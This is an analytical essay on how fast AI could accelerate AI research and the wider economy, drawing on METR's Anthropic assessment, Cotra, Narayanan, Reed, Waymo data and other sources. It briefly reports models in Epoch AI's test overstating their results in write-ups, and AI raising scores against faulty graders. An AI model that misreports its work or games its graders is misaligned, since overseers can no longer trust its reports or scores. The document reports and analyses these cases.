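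In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes this as a finding about the next year. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

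### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

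The public benchmark scores support an acceleration by a factor of between 1.1 and nearly 3. The case for a factor near 2 is stronger if one trusts METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and the case for AI's 80% share depends almost entirely on that reading. There is some reason to trust METR, because it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work.

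Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April it said that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its research pace. In August it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

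The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

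### From twice the pace to ten times the researcher

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra also argues in three steps that doubling the overall pace requires speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, perhaps tenfold.

1. **From capability to software.** Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute grew no faster than before, software had to supply all of the acceleration. When the two contribute equally at first, doubling the total means tripling the pace of software progress. When software contributes two-thirds, its pace must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
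2. **From software to labour.** Software progress needs both researchers and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and that experiment compute has not sped up. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, so software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten.

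A tenfold speed-up here means that each Anthropic researcher gets as much done as if ten days passed inside the company for every day outside. Meetings, reading and thinking would all have to go ten times as fast. Having ten times as many staff would achieve less, since large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. By its definition, a company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to swap its AI for staff who did four hours' work in every hour.

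Cotra finds some support for the tenfold figure in informal polls where Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of about twelvefold from the best internal model. But staff answered those polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of such gains. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey (METR 2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

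Counting code gives a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity at METR, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under those assumptions, research speeds up by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, coding must have become even faster to produce so much code, which frees more time for everything else.

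Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5, because some of the extra code is probably padding or of little use. One rough estimate is that AI-assisted code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, which would lower the speed-up to about two. AI has also improved since the spring and helps with tasks other than coding, so the current figure could be well above 2.5. Reaching ten within a few months would still require a very large change.

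Kwa also calculates that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of research output. Cotra's figure of ten is higher because it is for doubling overall capability growth, only part of which comes from research, and because it includes an allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

### How much credit belongs to experiment compute

Cotra's second step depends on how much computing power Anthropic gives to experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become several times as productive has a strong reason to give them several times as much computing power for experiments. Otherwise many of their extra ideas would go untested.

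Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, the pace rises by a factor of K. Measured in logarithms, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. METR attributes 80% of the total acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% of the total to AI's direct help, the largest share, and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% comes from neither.

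The same reasoning greatly reduces the speed-up that Cotra infers. The table shows how much faster researchers would need to work to produce a given pace of software progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption about research | Software progress 2 times as fast | Software progress 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute on its old trend, labour's weight 1/2 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
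| Experiment compute on its old trend, labour's weight 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Experiment compute on its old trend, labour's weight 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| Experiment compute rises in step with labour (Tadepalli) | 2 times | 3 times |

The last row is close to Kwa's estimate from code. This supports Tadepalli only modestly, because Kwa's data come from the spring, while METR's estimate covers the year to October.

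There is little direct evidence that Anthropic made the adjustment Tadepalli describes. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A steady fourfold rise each year would already have contributed to the earlier pace of research, so compute could explain an acceleration only if the amount used for experiments grew faster than before. The spending total doesn't show whether it did, because much of the money may go to training models and serving customers.

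Some of METR's interviews fit Tadepalli's account. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, one researcher said that ideas and computing power now limited the work and writing code no longer did.

Extra chips may also be hard to get. If each additional chip is more expensive than the last, or takes more away from training or customers, a company will add fewer and AI's direct share of the joint gain will be larger. In Greenblatt's formula, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about two and a half times whenever its quantity doubles. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic was simply slow to move chips to experiments, since frontier companies pay close attention to how they allocate them.

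METR and Tadepalli may also be counting the same thing differently. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments only because AI had made it worth having, METR could reasonably credit AI with the result. That tells us what would have happened without AI, but to forecast whether the acceleration will continue, we need to know what must keep growing to sustain it.

Suppose software progress is now three times its old pace, and that labour and experiment compute are both three times their old trend. To reach ten times the old pace, labour would have to rise to ten times its old trend if compute did the same, or to about 27 times if compute stayed at three times. A shortage of chips, or a legal limit on them, could therefore more easily slow an acceleration that relies on compute. This reliance also makes METR's finding of no bottlenecks less reassuring about the longer term, because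 Anthropic might have avoided a shortage in 2026 by spending more on compute.

A company could settle much of this by publishing how much computing power it gives to experiments each quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

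### Research without a person in charge

Experiments that give AI a whole research problem show much less progress than the figures from inside Anthropic. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

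In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents two questions from research that was not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

These tests are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because its researchers still choose the ideas and judge the results. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take may find more good ones, even if the AI writing the code would have chosen ideas badly. This matches Anthropic's April description of the acceleration as concentrated in engineering and weaker in research judgement.

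The tests are evidence against treating a tenfold speed-up of researchers as a sign that AI is close to replacing them, but the evidence is limited. Epoch's main comparison covers one method and two models, and Kirgis and colleagues' comparison covers two questions. Anthropic's staff also use stronger models than those available to the public, and METR's interviews suggest that AI may soon make autonomous contributions.

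### From a measured speed-up to a date

To turn a measured speed-up into a date, forecasters must estimate how far today's AI is from doing all of the research and how quickly it will close that gap. *AI 2027* describes one path for comparison. Its progress multiplier excludes gains from more computing power, so the comparable figure today is Cotra's two- to threefold pace of software progress. The scenario's multiplier reaches three in January 2027, so Anthropic would be about three months ahead of the scenario at the upper end of Cotra's range and a few months behind at the lower end. If events then followed the scenario, superintelligence would arrive between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. Cotra's own naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, puts it within a year.

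The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment. Its forecasters think AI is more likely to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027 than to be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of that year. They therefore see a substantial chance that progress slows or that other work proves harder to automate than AI research.

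It also depends on conditions that METR did not measure. It assumes no deliberate slowdown, and it needs the acceleration at one company to continue into 2027, through stages of research where AI's usefulness is still unproven. Kwa notes that the project's approach to labour and compute resembles the formula behind Cotra's calculation, so a shortage of experiment compute would matter here too.

Disagreement about how much AI now speeds up research may change such dates less than one would expect. If no research task can substitute for another, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the work, and a 2.5-fold speed-up requires at least 60%. In Tadepalli's earlier model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete automates 60% of the work still left to people. Going from 60% automated to 90% then takes about one and a half doublings, or six months if AI doubles that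 length every four months. The dates depend much more on whether the last 10% can be automated at the same rate as the rest. If it consists of judgements that AI learns slowly, the same data are compatible with full automation being many years away.

### Tasks without clear answers

The benchmarks behind METR's estimate contain few such judgements. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. The pace of progress on those tasks could double without changing on messier ones. METR lists this as one way its finding could overstate the acceleration.

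AI companies can train models directly on tasks that a program can grade, so scores may rise fastest on those tasks. A program can't grade many of the most important decisions in research, such as which question to pursue, when to abandon an approach and whether a surprising result is an error. It may take months to learn whether a decision was right, and even then nobody knows what the alternative would have produced.

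Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Once a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks in a test, its score can't show how much more it can do. Harder tests of the same kind would fix this, but they would still measure work with a known answer. Kirgis and colleagues avoided that problem by asking researchers to judge the agents' results, which limited them to a sample of two.

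## Learning, testing and adoption in the real world

Like AI research, most work outside AI companies can't be graded by a program, and mistakes in it can also cost money or injure people. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that this limits how fast AI can progress.

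An AI that books travel, for example, has to encounter the unusual failures of real airlines, websites and customers before it can learn to handle them, and the rare ones appear only after a lot of use. Few people want their trip to go wrong while the AI is still learning, so use grows slowly and the AI learns slowly too. Narayanan doesn't expect engineers to keep writing a rule for every unusual case forever. AI can learn to handle these cases, but much of that learning will have to happen while it does real tasks inside real organisations.

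How soon a company can release an AI system depends on the consequences of its errors as well as on how easy it is to collect data. Narayanan contrasts OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, with an agent that shops. A reader can ignore the bad parts of a report, but a shopping agent may have spent the money before the user notices a mistake. A company can therefore release the report writer early and improve it while people use it. The risk of errors is less of a limit on people who want to cause harm, because they do not need to wait until a system is safe.

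### From invention to wide use

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. In their account, a new technology goes through four stages. The measures in the table come from slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

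| Stage | What happens | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods and capabilities | Benchmarks | Researchers need feedback from earlier products in use |
| Innovation | Companies build products on them | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | Products become reliable through learning by doing |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | People learn new skills and habits at human speed |
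| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit them | Economic indicators | Many people have to agree to each change |

Factory electrification shows why adoption can take decades. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Early figures for AI show a similar gap between trying a technology and relying on it. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By the slides' estimate, this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which in effect assumes that AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive.

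Earlier stages also depend on later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that in this picture, inventors and product developers can advance only with feedback from the people who use their work. This dependence makes adoption relevant to takeoff speed. If a company needs its customers to improve its AI, slow adoption holds back capability as well as delaying the AI's effects, so no backlog of unused advances builds up. If the company could perfect its AI in private, slow adoption would only delay the effects.

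### How many miles show that a car is safe

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of this kind of limit. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The simplest case is one in which nobody dies:

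1. If the true death rate is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−pn).
2. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need so many miles that a rate of p would produce no deaths only 5% of the time. That means e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = 3.0.
3. With p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Better engineering would not shorten the test, which takes this long because the event it measures is rare even among human drivers.

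A larger fleet shortens the time testing takes. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported in October that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was covering 50 million miles a quarter. The table extends the calculation to cases in which some people have died.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Time at Waymo's current pace |
|---|---|---|
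| 0 | 275 million | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.9 years |

In September, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) put Waymo's total at 271 million miles without a driver. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would drive another four million in about a week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million.

Passing that number completes the test only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. If that death counts, Waymo needs 435 million miles, which it would reach about ten months after the September total at its current pace.

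Even with enough miles, two problems would remain. The national rate covers rural highways as well as the city streets where robotaxis do much of their driving. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so many of the miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. A strict test would start again with each major change, although discarding all the earlier evidence would make little sense.

We can get an answer much sooner from less serious crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 crashes where people would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be luck. Waymo's own figures are more favourable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)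 reports the company's count of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. That figure depends on how Waymo estimates the number of crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads.

Second Thoughts traces Waymo's technology back 20 years, which supports Narayanan on how long the early stages take. Waymo's history also shows how much the limit loosens once a system has earned some trust. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo can now collect in 17 months the mileage that would have taken RAND's hundred cars over a decade. Takeoff speed depends on whether AI will have to repeat those 20 years in every other occupation.

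### Staged testing in Utah

Utah is trying a quicker way to build trust in AI that prescribes medicine. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a state-approved pilot began on 5 October. An AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, and the doctor's role shrinks as the number of patients grows. The last column applies the self-driving calculation to the pilot, showing how high the rate of serious errors could still be, with 95% confidence, if none had turned up by the end of the stage.

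| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription in advance | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These numbers are small because the pilot's errors should do little harm. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A test of 500 people would miss most dangers that affect one patient in 10,000, and finding those reliably would take about 30,000 patients. That gap may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would not be for a drug that can stop someone's heart, which is one reason drug trials are so much larger.

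The pilot also gets its quickest feedback from doctors' reviews, which are a substitute for the results patients care about. A doctor can say within minutes whether a prescription looks right, but it takes weeks to find out whether it clears the patient's skin. If the AI and the doctor make the same mistake, the review won't reveal it.

Still, this design doesn't require decades. Its stages are defined by numbers of patients, so a popular service could pass 500 quickly, and a state could run many such pilots at once. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. If Narayanan is right, tests like these will take longer as the consequences of errors become more serious. Much of AI's economic value is in work where errors have serious consequences.

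### Why mathematics moved so quickly

Neither of Narayanan's two obstacles applies in mathematics. A proof-checking program such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it. An AI can try thousands of proofs and find out whether each one is valid, and a failed attempt harms nobody.

Progress in 2026 was correspondingly sudden. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version in Lean existed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than people had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

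This counts against any general rule that AI must improve gradually, but it is compatible with Narayanan's narrower claim about work where feedback is slow and errors have serious consequences. AI's pace of progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its pace in, say, business management. It does show what might happen in another field if someone found a fast and reliable way to check answers there.

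AI research lies between the two, since a program can grade some of its results but not others. Tom Reed makes an argument about how far AI can get by improving what it can measure.

### Reed's case that AI needs deployment

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that fully automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep raising its scores without getting much better at most things outside the laboratory.

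The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models. Reed cites AI that beats Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't work as a lawyer and loses at tic-tac-toe, and explains that models become good at what they get to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, says each exercise takes an engineer about a week and is meant to correct a single failure in a leading model. If progress comes from correcting failures one at a time, automating AI research would not suddenly give models all the abilities they lack.

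AI companies would need the right data to supply the missing practice. For most tasks, Reed argues, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI can learn to write convincing strategy tips for the card game *Dominion* without learning to win. Programming is an exception because code is the finished work, and the internet contains a lot of it.

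Many people reply that better algorithms will let AI learn from much less data. Reed doubts that algorithms have improved much in this way so far, and suspects that better data explains more of the gain. Reed also thinks that AI companies have no relevant data for many tasks, so even learning a thousand times more from each example wouldn't help with those tasks.

Simulated practice might fill the gap, but Reed sees two obstacles. First, a simulation has to score the result, and the score may be wrong. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted. An AI trained against those graders could raise its score without writing code that the maintainers would accept.

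The other obstacle applies even to a perfect simulator. Whether a new product is any good depends on what millions of people want, and they form some of those preferences only when they face the choice, so the information doesn't exist beforehand for a simulator to use. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets generate knowledge that no central planner could gather in advance.

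Reed turns last to continual learning, the ability to keep learning while at work. An AI that could pick up any skill within hours of deployment would not need to practise beforehand. But Reed argues that to develop this ability, automated researchers would have to compare learning methods on a wide range of realistic problems, which they lack.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that AI will need a long time because it needs to be deployed in the real world. People learn new jobs in months or years, without millions of examples, because they bring general skills. An AI with comparable skills might need only a short period of deployment. Thousands of copies could work in different businesses at once, and each could learn from the experience of all the others, much as the whole Waymo fleet can improve after one car encounters an odd junction.

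Some lessons would still take years to learn. A company that tries a new strategy may wait that long for the result, and trying a thousand strategies in parallel doesn't make any of the results arrive sooner. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for skills whose consequences appear slowly, such as running a large company or governing a country. It is weaker for jobs like customer service, where thousands of attempts a day succeed or fail within minutes.

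AI can be deployed without waiting for existing firms to reorganise. Reed suggests that AI companies may enter industries themselves, one at a time, to get the experience they need. A new firm built around AI would skip much of the slow fourth stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it would still need customers and, in many industries, a licence.

### If judgement improves more slowly than everything else

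Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post from November, puts numbers on a milder version of Reed's worry. It adapts the model that Lifland and colleagues used for their November forecast, and divides AI research into three steps:

1. Researchers run small experiments, and their judgement determines how good the experiments are.
2. They try the best result at full scale. Bodkin calls the share of the gain that survives *transfer*.
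3. The gain in measured performance produces some gain in what the researchers really wanted, such as a more useful model. How well the measure tracks this is its *validity*.

Suppose a new training method adds ten points to a small model's score. If 60% of that gain remains at full scale, and half of the remaining gain reflects real usefulness, the method adds three points of real improvement. A researcher with good taste chooses ideas that keep more of their gain at both steps.

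AI can practise judging transfer, because each large training run shows how well the small experiments predicted its results. Judging validity is harder to practise, because nobody has a reliable measure of what the scores leave out. Bodkin therefore keeps the original model's assumption that AI's judgement of transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but assumes that its judgement of validity improves by only half a standard deviation. If research taste follows a bell curve, a gain of three standard deviations would move an average researcher into the top one in 740, while a gain of half a standard deviation would move them ahead of only 69% of researchers.

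The milestone in the model is AI that outperforms top experts at every intellectual task. If both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If validity improves at the slower rate, it arrives in February 2029.

Making one essential skill improve at a sixth of the rate delays the milestone by 20 months in the model. That is a long time for anyone trying to prepare, but far shorter than the decades Narayanan expects. The delay is this short partly because everything else in the model keeps accelerating. The slow skill gains half a standard deviation a year at the 2025 pace of research, so it gains several times that when research runs several times faster.

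Bodkin assumed the figure of one half, and no one has measured it. If AI could not improve its judgement of validity at all without deployment, as Reed's argument implies for many fields, the delay could be much longer. The model also assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year whatever happens.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly measures the part of research taste that is easier to score. Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured taste by how much computing power a participant's experiments needed to reach a given score. By this measure, a model that matches an expert with half the computing power has twice the expert's taste.

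Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. By this measure, the taste of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The final scores show no such acceleration and have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be true if experts' progress levels off late in a task, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in computing power. It is therefore unclear whether research taste has begun to improve faster.

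*TasteVal* makes Bodkin's fast rate more plausible for judgement that AI can practise against a score. It does not test the slow rate, because Sherburn supplied the problems and a score for each. Researchers are given neither when they have to decide which problem matters or whether a score is the right one.

### Cotra's reply about transfer

Cotra doubts that each job will need a large supply of its own data. AI companies might train a model on games, code and simulated workplaces, where practice is easy to arrange, and use it heavily inside the company. What the model learns there may carry over to messier work. In Cotra's illustration, ten million rounds of practice on video games might cut the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000.

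Cotra thinks the skills that matter most are noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. On this view, current models are unreliable mainly because they are still worse than people at both. If they caught up, reliability might improve in many jobs at once, without years of finding and fixing rare failures in each. The uneven abilities that Reed expects to last could then even out quite suddenly.

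This leads to Cotra's larger worry, that companies may put most of their effort into AI that does AI research and sell just enough products to keep investors interested. They would have little reason to spend years perfecting an AI travel agent if a much more capable AI would soon make the job easy. The outside world would then encounter that more capable AI with little experience of weaker versions. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because companies need to deploy AI to learn, and he points out that they have had to put far more work into products than they hoped.

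Simulation is useful to Waymo, but it depends on data from real driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes simulated traffic that, unlike a replay of recorded traffic, reacts to what the car does. If the car brakes, the vehicles behind it respond. Waymo uses the simulation to test rare dangers, such as a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a freeway, before its cars meet them on the road. It has simulated tens of billions of miles, far more than it has driven, and combines them with data from years of real driving.

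Even if skills learned in simulation transferred perfectly to the real world, testing could still slow AI down. An AI that learned to drive entirely in simulation might need no real miles to become safe, but it would still need 275 million to demonstrate a low death rate by RAND's method. Regulators could accept simulated evidence instead, or a company could go ahead without proof. Testing therefore delays AI only as long as people insist on it, whereas a lack of data would delay even a company willing to take any risk.

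### What would change their minds

Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing evidence against the speed limit would be a real-world skill developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as self-driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Waymo doesn't qualify, because its cars have driven so far on real roads. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't either, because a program can check them.

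Narayanan would also be persuaded if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Commercial assistants are harder to interpret. Narayanan said that one that worked well with little setup by 2026 would be a big shift, but companies improve such products by studying how customers use them. A good assistant's success might therefore owe as much to learning through deployment as to avoiding it.

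The two also discussed testing whether an AI could become fluent in an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook alone, which would isolate the ability to learn from little data. Cotra knew of one attempt, but real fluency was not its goal.

Evidence about ordinary work is mixed. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reports research finding that AI is improving across many workplace tasks, without sudden jumps. The lack of jumps fits Narayanan's view. The breadth fits Cotra's view somewhat better than Reed's view that skills are added one by one, though companies could also produce broad improvement by training AI on many kinds of work at once.

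Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing AI lead teams inside AI companies, make purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change many of the views in the conversation. Of the observations that could change those views, this one has come closest to happening. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic has published a chart of how far AI has automated its internal work.

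The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at zero. Narayanan welcomed the chart but did not take it as a sign that superintelligence was approaching. Narayanan argues that companies where AI writes nearly all the code have sped up only moderately, and that it is unclear whether their customers are better off. AI may also help each researcher get more done but slow the field by leading researchers towards the same ideas. People still do the work that connects one task to the next, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify.

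METR's finding weakens the comparison with ordinary software companies. METR measured how fast the models improved rather than how much code people wrote, so the extra output at Anthropic does seem to have led to better results, at least on tasks with clear answers. The finding doesn't show that AI is trusted with broad authority over staff and money, which is what Cotra described. On the evidence so far, Narayanan's condition is partly met in research and engineering and has not been shown to hold elsewhere in the company.

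Cotra did not list reassuring signs, but the conversation implies some. Cotra would prefer a world in which AI needs a lot of separate data for each job, because harms would then appear first in small forms and people could respond to them. The rejected research papers from July and the weak results in Epoch AI's October experiment are modest evidence for that world, since in both cases strong coding skill did not carry over to open-ended research. However, Anthropic's staff already work with stronger models than the public can use, which is the situation Cotra feared, though the company also sells its models widely.

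Narayanan's position has become more conditional. In the 2025 conversation, Narayanan predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, likewise applied their thesis to AI that improves itself. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improving AI. Narayanan still doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but the exception now covers the case Cotra had asked about.

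## Science, medicine and manufacturing

Even if self-improving AI made expert thinking abundant, physical technology would still depend on cells that take days to grow, trials that take years and factories that someone has to build. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, asks how fast science could advance under those conditions in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

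### What thinking cannot hurry

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei argues that research will likewise gain little from extra intelligence once something else is in short supply, and lists five things that could be:

| Limit | Example | How AI might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and one experiment often has to wait for the results of another | Run experiments in parallel, or replace animal studies with tests on cells |
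| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | Small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems | Very little |
| Human rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Complexity is the least obvious of these limits. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

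Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back most at first, and less as it finds ways around them. His central guess is that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill is scarce. Some discoveries also come surprisingly late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many able researchers could pursue them at the same time and perhaps make them ten times as often.

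Amodei is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. The tenfold figure is a guess that relies partly on hindsight. A discovery that now seems to have come late may have had to wait for other tools, and AI could shorten that wait only by speeding up the development of those tools.

### A drug programme with almost instant thinking

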